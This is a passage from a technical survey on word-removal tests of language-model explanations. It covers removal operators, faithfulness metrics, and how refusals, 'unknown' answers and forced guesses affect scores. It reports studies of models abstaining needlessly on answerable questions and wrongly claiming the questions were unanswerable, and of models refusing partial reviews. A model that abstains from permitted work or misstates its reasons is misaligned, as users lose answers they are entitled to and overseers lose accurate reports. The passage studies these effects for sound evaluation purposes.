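One response is to warn the model about missing words, as Madsen and colleagues did by stating in their classification prompt that the paragraph "can contain redacted words marked with [REDACTED]". They used the same prompt for full and partial texts, so only the review differed. Llama 2's accuracy on full texts hardly changed whether the prompt mentioned [REDACTED], [REMOVED] or no marker, but this does not establish that the model processes redacted reviews as intended.

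Madsen and colleagues also cite the redactions that the models made themselves, arguing that text written by a model must be in-distribution for it. With the largest Llama 2, these redactions gave nearly the same faithfulness results as redactions a program made from the model's word list. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the markers caused no problem.

The check is weaker than it sounds because a model can write unusual text when prompted to, and because both sets of reviews contained the same markers, so any disturbance from them would have affected both. The agreement also did not hold for every model. On film reviews, Mistral did best with word lists, while the larger Falcon model did best with its own redactions.

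Another reply is to replace the removed words with fluent text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a sentence so that it fits a given label. They masked the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and had the editor fill the gaps with text that favoured the opposite label. They then increased the masked share by 10 percentage points at a time until the prediction changed or half the tokens were masked. With one editor and the fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2, this procedure masked an average of 33.5% of the tokens using a gradient-based ranking, compared with 44.6% using a random ranking.

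The editor's sentences are normal input for the model (bottom row of the table), but the procedure no longer tests removal. An editor that replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful" adds evidence for a negative label. If the label then changes, the test shows that replacing those words was an effective way to reverse the review's meaning. This is weaker than showing that the original label depended on them.

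Researchers can also make partial inputs familiar to a model by training it on them. Hase and colleagues paired each training example with a copy that had the same label but was missing between 50% and 95% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on partial inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators, while accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points. However, this training rewards the model for guessing labels from fragments of text, and it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make the second point about a related method, arguing that anyone auditing a deployed model needs to test that model unchanged.

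Guide Labs avoids this difficulty by including masked text in training from the start. Its model Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), learned to reconstruct text in which random tokens had been masked, so a mask is a familiar sign that information is missing. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training on masked text makes occlusion with mask tokens much easier to justify for Steerling-8B, but not for models already trained in the usual way.

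### Results that depend on the operator

Basu and Chakraborty measured how often changing the way words are removed would change a test's conclusion. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples from each dataset. The explanations came from attention weights and gradients, not from the models' own statements. In each test they kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that indicated a label.

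Their measure is the share of the original prediction that survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction on the full text, $s(x_r)$ is the prediction when only the chosen tokens $r$ are left intact, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the prediction on an empty text. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the NSR with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which scores 0.78, while an empty text scores 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. With filler words instead of deletion, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and lowers the NSR to 0.39.

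The researchers also kept 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and applied the same operator. The win rate is the percentage of these random sets that the explanation beats. In the example, it is 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement. Chance would produce a win rate of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty count a result as evidence of faithfulness only if the win rate is at least 55%.

They also compute a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance:

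$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 sets has a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10, so a 92% win rate on a single review is only modest evidence. Averages over many reviews are more informative. The average win rates of attention-based explanations on film reviews were as follows.

| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
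|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2% | 52.7% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4% | 59.6% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 57.5% | 56.1% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 62.2% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| LFM2 | 45.4% | 45.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |

In the four tasks, changing how words were removed moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold. Three of the five are in this table: GPT-2 and DeepSeek on SST-2, and Llama 3.1 on IMDB. The largest gap, 44 points, was on the inference task, where Llama 3.2 scored 86.4% when words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced.

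Neither operator consistently gives higher win rates. Deletion did so for six of the seven models on the short SST-2 sentences, while replacement did so for four of the seven on the long IMDB reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, whereas replacement preserves its length. They advise researchers to report both operators and to treat any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. Mask tokens worked poorly as a third option in a smaller test with GPT-2 on SST-2, lowering the win rate for attention from 59.8% to about 13%.

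Some explanations also did worse than the random sets. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. A few of the 18 win rates, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, are too close to 50% to show that the explanation was worse than chance, but others are as low as 29.5%. In some film reviews, the gradient method picked out "a" and passed over adjectives such as "gorgeous".

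These results don't show how much the removal method affects tests of self-explanations, but they make it risky to compare studies directly. Huang and colleagues deleted words, while Madsen and colleagues replaced them with a marker, so some of the difference between their findings may come from the removal method.

### Scores that rise because more words remain

The amount of text left after removal can also distort a comparison. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in a method that randomly removes words, keeping each one with a probability equal to its attribution score, from 0 to 1. If "wonderful" scores 0.9 and "film" 0.2, "wonderful" stays in the text in 90% of the trials and "film" in 20%. An explanation does well if the model's output stays close to its original output.

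The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so more of the review remains when an explanation gives every word a high score. Huang and Chan showed this with Llama 3.1 on IMDB reviews.

| Source of the word scores | Expected words kept | Score for preserving the output |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
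| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers scored better than every established method in the table, although they contain no information about the model. They kept about four times as many words as most of the other methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average over the $m$ words equals a fixed target $\pi$:

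$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Every explanation then keeps the same expected number of words. The researchers repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combined the results. Random scores now came last on IMDB for both models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

The correction produced a less sensible ranking when Huang and Chan removed the high-scoring words instead of keeping them. On SST-2, random scores ranked first among nine methods for one model and second for the other. Either the established methods are poor at finding the words these models need in short reviews, or they find those words and the test cannot detect it. Huang and Chan removed words by replacing their vectors with zeros, which they acknowledge may itself create input unfamiliar to the models.

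Self-explanations can be distorted in the same way whenever the model chooses how many words to name, as in Madsen and colleagues' tests. Removing the same number of random words from the review would show how much of the effect comes from the length of the list.

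## Refusals, "unknown" answers and guesses on incomplete text

After removing the important words, the experimenter asks the model for a label again. The model may return one, write that it cannot tell, describe the text as neutral or request the rest of the review. Researchers have to decide what each response shows about the explanation, and their decisions can greatly change the model's score.

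### Kinds of response

The table shows invented responses to what is left of "A great film with wonderful acting" after an experimenter has removed "great" and "wonderful".

| Kind of response | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't classify this." | The model will not or cannot do the task |
| Request for the full text | "Part of the review seems to be missing. Could you send the rest?" | The text looks incomplete |
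| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | The evidence for a label is missing |
| "Neutral" | "Neutral" | The text expresses no opinion, or a balanced one |
| Hedged label | "Hard to say, but probably positive" | The evidence is weak but favours one label |
| Confident label | "Positive" | The remaining words are enough, or the model is guessing |

An abstention is any response that gives neither a positive nor a negative label. The first four rows are all abstentions, but they are not interchangeable.

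"Neutral" describes the sentiment of a text, whereas "unknown" means that there is too little evidence to judge it. "The film is 112 minutes long and takes place in Lyon" is neutral. "A [REDACTED] film with [REDACTED] acting" probably expressed an opinion before the redaction, but nobody can tell which. The better answer therefore depends partly on how the experimenter removed the words. With plain deletion, the model sees "A film with acting", a complete phrase with no opinion, so "neutral" is a good answer. "Unknown" is better when visible markers show that words are missing.

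A "neutral" answer can also mean that the sentiment is mixed. If a favourable review contains a few complaints and the experimenter removes the strongest praise, the remaining text may be evenly balanced. "Neutral" is then a sensible label for that text rather than a sign that words are missing, and the change in label shows that the removed words evidently mattered to the first answer.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because the cause may have nothing to do with the removed words. A model might refuse to process a review that describes violence, or treat a garbled sentence as a mistake by the user. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small study of how models respond when their reference material answers only part of a question, Mohammadi (2026) counted refusals on safety or policy grounds separately so that frequent refusals would not make a model look more careful than it was. Mohammadi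 also counted hedged claims as claims. By that rule, "Hard to say, but probably positive" is a positive label.

### The refusals that ChatGPT gave

Huang and colleagues write that chat models without any guidance "sometimes will refuse to provide an answer" when given partial reviews, so they ask the models for a best guess. Their example of a partial review is "This a really movie with music and intricate", the remains of a sentence that praised a film's music and plot.

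They give no rate, and they do not describe which reviews led to refusals, how many words were missing or how the refusals were worded. The remark concerns the design of their prompts. In all the prompts they went on to use, they told ChatGPT not to worry about whether the sentence made sense, so the rate cannot be worked out from their main results.

Madsen and colleagues state the finding more strongly, writing that ChatGPT "resists classifying as positive or negative sentiment when information is missing". They omit the word "sometimes" and present missing information as the cause. Huang and colleagues did mention the ambiguity of partial inputs, but their example is also ungrammatical, and a model might refuse it for that reason alone. It would help to separate the causes by testing "Movie great a this really is", which is scrambled but clearly favourable, and "A film with acting", which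 is grammatical but expresses no opinion. A model that refuses only the first is reacting to the grammar.

Occasional refusals are a nuisance that a change of prompt might remove. But if a model reliably declined to label any review that had lost its important words, researchers could use its refusals as the measurement.

### Abstention as the signal

Madsen and colleagues built their test on the second possibility. For each review, they ran three separate sessions. The model classified the full review in the first, listed the important words in the second and classified the redacted review in the third.

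The classification prompt offered the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown", the last for text that the model could not classify because information was missing. An explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the redacted review, and the faithfulness score is the share of explanations that are faithful. The test does not need confidence figures, which Madsen and colleagues consider poorly calibrated in the ChatGPT experiments. It also explicitly allows the model to decline to classify incomplete text, which Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent.

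This rule requires more than a change in the answer. Suppose a model labels a review negative, then labels it positive once the listed words are removed. Those words affected the prediction, so a test based on decision flips would count the result as a success. Under a literal reading of the rule, however, the result is a failure because the model still classified the review.

How to score "neutral" is less clear, since the rule does not mention it. "Neutral" is arguably a classification, so a strict reading would again count the explanation as a failure. But if a glowing review becomes neutral when the listed words are removed, those words carried its sentiment, and calling the explanation unfaithful seems unreasonable.

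Refusals raise a similar problem. Madsen and colleagues discarded responses that were not meaningful, such as an apology that, as an AI, the model cannot do the task. That is reasonable when a refusal has nothing to do with the missing words. But when a model refuses because too little of the review is left, the refusal is equivalent to "unknown", and discarding it leaves a success out of the results.

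To see how much these choices can matter, suppose a model classifies 100 full reviews correctly. After redaction, it answers "unknown" for 40 of them, "neutral" for 20 and the original label for 30, and it refuses to answer for the other 10.

| Responses that count as success | Refusals | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" only | Count as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| "Unknown" only | Discarded | 40 of 90, or 44% |
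| "Unknown" and "neutral" | Discarded | 60 of 90, or 67% |
| "Unknown", "neutral" and refusals | Count as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% |

The score for the same responses ranges from 40% to 70%, depending on the scoring rule. A study that uses abstention as its signal should therefore publish the number of responses of each kind, so that readers can recalculate the score under another rule.

Instructions outside the classification prompt may also affect how readily a model abstains, and these differed between models. Madsen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Mistral without a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They gave Falcon its default system prompt, which says that Falcon "will never decline to answer a question". This may not have discouraged Falcon from answering "unknown", since the classification prompt listed that as an answer, and the larger Falcon did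 well on film reviews when it made its own redactions.

### The Ned Kelly review

One of the reviews that Madsen and colleagues print in full is of a film about Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw. The reviewer considers the story important to Australians but calls the film "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", complaining specifically that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent.

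The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled the review negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as important words. A program replaced both with markers, leaving "this movie is [REDACTED]" and "the [REDACTED] film I have seen in a long time". Llama 2 answered "negative" again, so the explanation failed the test. The result was the same in all six versions of the prompts, which used either [REDACTED] or [REMOVED] as the marker and asked what the sentiment is, what "you" would say or what a human would say.

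The second answer is reasonable. The reviewer calls the story important and continues with "but", which suggests that the first missing text was a criticism. Both complaints are still there. On its own, the sentence with the second gap could have contained "best" as easily as "worst", but the rest of the review makes "worst" much more likely. Most human readers would probably call the redacted review negative too.

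Llama 2's list therefore did not meet the request, which was for the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. "Awful" and "worst" may still have been the main reason for the original label, even though the rest of the review was enough for the same answer after they were removed.

When Llama 2 redacted the review itself, it hid "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst" in place. When the prompt mentioned "you" or "a human", it hid more words, including "Ned" and "Australians", but still left "awful" and "worst". Redaction usually means hiding names and other identifying details, and Llama 2 seems to have treated the review like a confidential document. It again labelled the result negative, which is unsurprising because the strongest criticism remained.

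Both explanations count as unfaithful, although the word list names the two most negative words in the review and the redaction hides neither. A yes-or-no result cannot distinguish a nearly complete list from a useless one. One argument that markers cause no trouble is that word lists and self-made redactions lead to similar scores. This example weakens that argument, because the two explanations received the same verdict without sharing any words.

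Abstention is easier to interpret when an answer depends on a single word. Madsen and colleagues also used bAbI, a collection of very short artificial stories with questions such as where a character is. Given "Mary went back to the office" and a sentence about John, Llama 2 listed "back" and "office" as the important words. With those redacted, it answered that Mary's location was unknown. The story contained no other clue to where she was, whereas many words in a film review usually indicate its sentiment.

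In another bAbI example, Llama 2 abstained even though nothing was missing. The story placed Mary in the hallway, but the prompt mentioned that words might be redacted and offered "unknown" as an answer. Llama 2 rewrote the story with the location redacted, then answered "unknown" based on that version. The input apparently also contained a stray comment from Llama 2's previous response, which may have affected the answer. One odd response is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model might abstain because the prompt suggests it rather than because evidence is missing.

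### Abstention Inflation

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Half came from FLD, a synthetic dataset, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Every question had a definite answer. The models answered once with "true" and "false" as the only options, and once with "unknown" added.

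Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points when "unknown" was available, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this Abstention Inflation. The following paragraphs explain how the last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "unknown" | Accuracy with "unknown" | Abstentions | Implied share of guesses |
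|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 24.0% |

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks. A model that cannot solve a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of guessing right, so its accuracy will drop if it honestly answers "unknown" instead. Abstaining on 34.5% of questions would lower accuracy by about 17 points even if the model had been guessing on all of them.

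The last column estimates the share of questions the model guessed on as twice its error rate, because if every wrong answer is an unlucky guess, there should be one lucky guess for each. In every row, the model abstained on no more questions than this estimate. GPT-5.4-nano's abstention on 69% of FLD questions would be reasonable if it had originally solved 24% of them and guessed the rest, which would produce its original accuracy of 61.9%. Ling and colleagues present this result as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more questions than it had answered correctly.

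These totals do not show whether the models abstained on the right questions. To test this, Ling and colleagues asked the questions the models had abstained on again, without the "unknown" option. The models answered 66.1% of them correctly, compared with the about 50% expected if they had abstained only where they would have been guessing.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of these questions that the model can solve, and assume that it guesses on the rest with an even chance of success. The probability of a correct answer is then

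$$P = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \alpha), \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha = 2P - 1.$$

With $P = 0.661$, $\alpha$ is about 0.32. By this estimate, the models could have solved roughly a third of the questions they declined, and about half of their correct answers in the second round were lucky guesses. Ling and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound, but it assumes that guesses are right half the time. If partial understanding made them right 60% of the time, $\alpha$ would fall to 0.15.

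The result also varied from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and dataset. The lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This combination had by far the largest fall in accuracy, but it gives the least support to the claim that the model could have answered.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "unknown" with an irrelevant word, "triangular" or "cerulean". The abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's explanation was that it could not determine the answer and would choose "cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". This shows that models will use any spare option to avoid committing to an answer, almost regardless of what the option means. They may still have a reason to do so, since a person who was unsure and had to choose between "true", "false" and "cerulean" might well make the same choice.

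The models responded to the content of the questions as well as to the list of options. On logic questions whose correct answer was "unknown", they chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on answerable ones. They also abstained more on FLD questions that needed more steps of deduction. Ling and colleagues then asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was unanswerable. The models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases, even though all of these questions were answerable, so a model's stated reason for abstaining cannot replace a test.

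This study did not include sentiment classification, so its relevance to word-removal tests is an inference. Positive and negative are opposites, like true and false, which makes the two tasks similar. But the same addition lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on ordinary questions with four options, and Madsen and colleagues also offered four answers. Two of their four answers avoid taking a side, so their setup doesn't closely match either case. In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) increased abstention mainly in the smaller models, so the problem may be milder in large ones.

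The link with difficulty is the main concern because removing any words from a review makes it harder to classify. A model that tends to answer "unknown" when a task gets harder will sometimes do so whichever words are missing. Its explanations would then pass the test of Madsen and colleagues more often than they should.

### Guessing when abstention would be right

Other current studies have found the opposite error. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no remaining option was valid, and said that a wrong choice would lose a point and an abstention would lose none. Every model still sometimes chose an invalid option.

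| Model | Invalid choices, all questions | Invalid choices, questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.2% | 45.5% |

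The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly in every run when the right option was available. This restriction serves a similar purpose to Madsen and colleagues' use of only correctly classified reviews, since a model that could not answer the original question would be unlikely to detect that the right option was missing. It lowers the error rates only slightly. The figures for Qwen3-8B call for some caution because only about 77% of its responses were usable.

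A question with a missing answer option is still complete, unlike a text with a missing word. But the study tests the same kind of behaviour as a word-removal test, since the model has to notice that a correct answer is no longer available and decline to choose another. Models' failure rates in the study differ by a factor of five.

The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the size of the penalty. When Kim and Jung mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash made invalid choices on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. An explicit warning that there might be no valid option reduced that rate to 9.1%. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference.

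Mohammadi also found that wording strongly affects how models handle missing information. The models received three-part questions, such as one about the tuition fees for a master's degree, the living costs and the right to work part-time, with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. Without an instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts it did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence asking the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps reduced these figures to 0% and 6%, but Llama then withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

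Mohammadi describes the study as a pilot. It has only 30 cases, all written by one person, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge. A stronger judge found somewhat more unsupported claims, but the instruction still had a very large effect. This suggests that a classification prompt that mentions redacted words and offers "unknown" may largely determine how often a model abstains.

*AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, released by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues in 2025, tests abstention across many datasets, including questions that lack necessary context. Ling and colleagues cite its finding that fine-tuning reduced abstention performance by 24%. They are concerned with needless abstention, whereas benchmarks of this kind focus mainly on failures to abstain.

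A single model can make both errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 15% to 39% of the logic questions it should have answered, and chose an invalid option for 16% of the mathematics questions on which it should have abstained. How often it abstains evidently depends on the task and the prompt, so a researcher cannot correct a result on film reviews by subtracting a model's general abstention rate.

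### Measuring how readily a model abstains

A word-removal test that relies on abstention needs to measure how often the model abstains on the reviews themselves. Three abstention rates are useful, all measured with the same prompt and list of answers: on full reviews, after removing random words, and after removing the words named in the explanation.

Abstentions on full reviews show how often the model declines to answer when no words have been removed. Madsen and colleagues partly account for this by keeping only the reviews that the model classified correctly. The model had therefore labelled every review in their test even though "unknown" was an option, so an abstention on the redacted version is a real change. But this selection also leaves out reviews on which the model abstained from the start, and these may be the subtler ones, for which good explanations are hardest to give.

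Selecting reviews in this way cannot show whether the choice of words mattered. A model might label every full review and then answer "unknown" as soon as it sees a few markers. In one response to a redacted news item, Llama 2 gave "several blank spaces in the paragraph" as part of its reason for answering "unknown". Random removals, with the same number of words and the same marker, measure the effect of the gaps themselves. If $A_{\text{named}}$ and $A_{\text{random}}$ are the abstention rates after the two kinds of removal, the part that an explanation can take credit for is

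$$A_{\text{named}} - A_{\text{random}}.$$

The comparison can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures for two models show.

| Abstention rate | Model that abstains readily | Model that guesses readily |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 10% | 1% |
| Random words removed | 45% | 5% |
| Named words removed | 60% | 30% |
| Difference between named and random | 15 points | 25 points |

The second model's explanations better identify the words that its labels depend on. The first model looks twice as faithful if we count only abstentions after the named words are removed, but most of those abstentions would have happened anyway.

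Random words drawn from the whole review will mostly be words like "the" and "of". Removing them does little to obscure the meaning, and removing almost any list of adjectives would obscure it more. Drawing the random words from the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the explanation did not name makes a stricter comparison. The experimenter should also repeat each query. Madsen and colleagues took one response per prompt, with settings that allowed little variation, but answers that vary little within one session may still change in a later one. In earlier work with randomness switched off, Mohammadi found that nine of ten runs of one case agreed on a single day, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite answer.

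## Prompts that force a best guess

Most tests need a label or a number for every text, so they can't score a reply like "I can't classify this" unless they were designed to handle abstentions. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote their prompts to make ChatGPT guess even when a sentence had lost most of its words.

### What a missing answer does to a score

If the model declines to label $x_{-w}$, the review with the word $w$ removed, then the occlusion value $f(x) - f(x_{-w})$ can't be computed. Yet $w$ may well be the most important word in the review, since the model could not answer without it.

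LIME can still run when some answers are missing, because a regression does not need every combination of words, but the scores change. In the earlier invented example, the prediction was 0.95 for "A great film with wonderful acting", 0.94 without either adjective and 0.50 without both, and LIME gave each adjective 0.225. Suppose the model abstains on "A film with acting" and the experimenter leaves that text out. The other three texts fit this formula exactly:

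$$f = 0.93 + 0.01\,z_{\text{great}} + 0.01\,z_{\text{wonderful}}$$

Each adjective's score drops from 0.225 to 0.01, and the formula predicts a confident 0.93 for the one text the model would not label.

Averages over many reviews have the same problem. In an invented example, a model gives each of ten positive reviews a prediction of 0.9 on the full text. The experimenter removes the words listed in each review's explanation and asks for the label twice, once with a prompt that forces a guess and once with a prompt that lets the model decline.

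| Reviews | Forced prediction after removal | Fall from 0.9 | Response when free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 | 0 | Label |
| 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Label |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Label |
| 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Abstention |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Abstention |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Abstention |

With a guess for every review, the average fall is 0.23. If the experimenter drops the four abstentions, it is only 0.07. In general, if a share $r$ of the cases goes missing, and the average fall is $m_{\text{lost}}$ in those cases and $m_{\text{kept}}$ in the rest, the score is too low by

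$$r\,(m_{\text{lost}} - m_{\text{kept}}),$$

which here is 0.4 × (0.475 − 0.067), or about 0.16. The error is small if abstentions are rare, or if they have nothing to do with the removed words.

It can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second explanation lists weaker words, whose removal lowers the prediction by 0.1 in all ten reviews and never causes an abstention. Its average of 0.10 is higher than the first explanation's 0.07, although the first explanation's words matter more than twice as much.

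Exclusions can be very large. Doi and colleagues asked Tulu-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to redact one word in each of 5,000 tweets. Only 886 of its answers met their format rules, compared with 4,706 after they had trained it to explain its labels. They excluded answers for badly formed explanations rather than refused labels, but the scores before and after training still come from different sets of tweets.

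An experimenter can instead keep the failed responses and give them a fixed score. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) asked eleven models 817 multiple-choice factual questions, using prompts that required an answer. Under each of two such prompts, 99.43% of the 8,987 answers contained exactly one option label, and Şenol counted the other 51 as wrong. That rule does not apply directly to word-removal tests, because a review with words removed has no correct label. The experimenter would have to decide in advance whether a failure to answer counts as a changed label.

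Şenol's results also suggest that forced answers contain information. In another condition, the models could abstain when they rated their own knowledge as poor. When forced to choose, the same models answered an average of about 69% of the abstained questions correctly. This is well below their overall accuracy of 87%, so they tended to abstain on harder questions, but many of their forced answers were evidently more than blind guesses.

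### The wording of the instruction

The prompts with which Huang and colleagues requested word scores have five features that make it hard to abstain.

| Feature | Wording or form | Response it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | "either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative)" | "Neutral" or "unknown" |
| Stated confidence | A decimal between 0 and 1 | Declining because the evidence is weak |
| Fixed syntax | Label and confidence as a pair in Python notation | An apology or a request for the full text |
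| Remark about sense | "It does not matter whether or not the sentence makes sense." | Objecting to garbled text |
| Best-guess instruction | "Do your best given the sentence." | Waiting for more information |

The remark about sense covers only one of the reasons to abstain. "A film with acting" makes sense but contains no opinion, so only the last line of the table applies to it. The prompt also doesn't tell ChatGPT that words are missing. ChatGPT may treat "This a really movie with music and intricate" as careless typing, whereas Madsen and colleagues told the model in their prompt to expect gaps. ChatGPT can express doubt only through the confidence figure.

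Huang and colleagues did not test these features separately, so their results do not show which of them prevented refusals. An experimenter could remove one feature at a time and count refusals on the same partial inputs. This would be worth doing because the features have different side effects. For example, if the two-label format were enough to prevent refusals, the experimenter could drop the remark about sense, which would make the prompt more like an ordinary request.

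The top-*k* prompts are gentler in that they do not ask ChatGPT to do its best, but they still describe "the coherence of the sentence" as "not relevant" and direct it to concentrate on sentiment. Their output rule is at least as strict. It allows only the words, the label and the confidence, "nothing more", which rules out an explanation of why the text is hard to classify.

The prompt with worked examples is the strictest. It keeps both sentences from the word-score prompts and adds, "It is imperative that you respond in the desired format", however invalid the sentence may be. The four examples also encourage a definite answer, since each has a label and a confidence between 0.75 and 0.99. Even a mixed review that praises a film but finds its ending "a bit lackluster" is labeled positive at 0.75. None of the examples is a fragment, so they show how to format an answer but not what to do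 when a text contains no evidence. Huang and colleagues dropped worked examples before the main experiments, so it remains unclear whether the stricter prompt made any difference.

### Forced choice with newer models

Later models also need such instructions, at least on some tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) compares what 25 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommend in 2,262 everyday dilemmas with the choices of ten people per dilemma. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. In another, the manager of a frightened team wonders whether to admit to being afraid too.

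In early trials by Taubenfeld and colleagues, most models frequently replied that either course of action was possible, so the researchers found it essential to force a choice. Their final prompt limits the reply to two sentences, requires exactly one of the two actions and includes the sentence, "Avoiding recommendations or recommending both possibilities is forbidden." Even then, the model they used to classify the replies could not identify a choice in 4% of them.

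The researchers omitted those replies, but they had put each dilemma to each model 20 times. At least ten usable replies remained in 99% of cases, so they lost hardly any whole dilemmas. A word-removal test that asks only once per partial input has no result for that input if the reply is omitted.

Taubenfeld and colleagues do not report how often models stayed neutral without the instruction. A dilemma also differs from a damaged review because both courses of action may be reasonable even when the user has given every relevant fact. But their reason for forcing a choice also applies to damaged reviews. They found that a non-committal reply often hides an inclination that a user could bring out by insisting. If the words left in a review produce such an inclination, a forced guess can reveal what a neutral reply would hide.

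### Other ways to obtain a label

The simplest alternative is to leave "neutral" and "unknown" off the list of labels. Doi and colleagues did this when they adapted the classification prompt of Madsen and colleagues. They kept the notice that the text may contain redacted words but asked for "either 'Positive' or 'Negative' in a single word". Like the best-guess instruction, this works through any chat interface, but a model can fail to follow it.

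Constrained decoding restricts the answer more reliably than an instruction in the prompt. At each step of the answer, a program blocks every token that would break a required format. If the format allows only "positive" and "negative", the model cannot write "unknown". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describe this kind of control for current models. The experimenter supplies a schema, which formally defines the answer's fields and their permitted values.

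OpenAI enforces numeric ranges, so an experimenter can restrict the confidence to between 0 and 1. Anthropic does not support minimum or maximum values, but it allows a list of permitted numbers, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Both services keep required fields in the order of the schema, so the schema also determines whether the explanation comes before or after the label.

Requiring a schema does not guarantee an answer from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A model can refuse on safety grounds instead of following the schema, and a reply can be cut off at the length limit. Both cases are easy to detect. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, and Anthropic marks them with a special stop reason.

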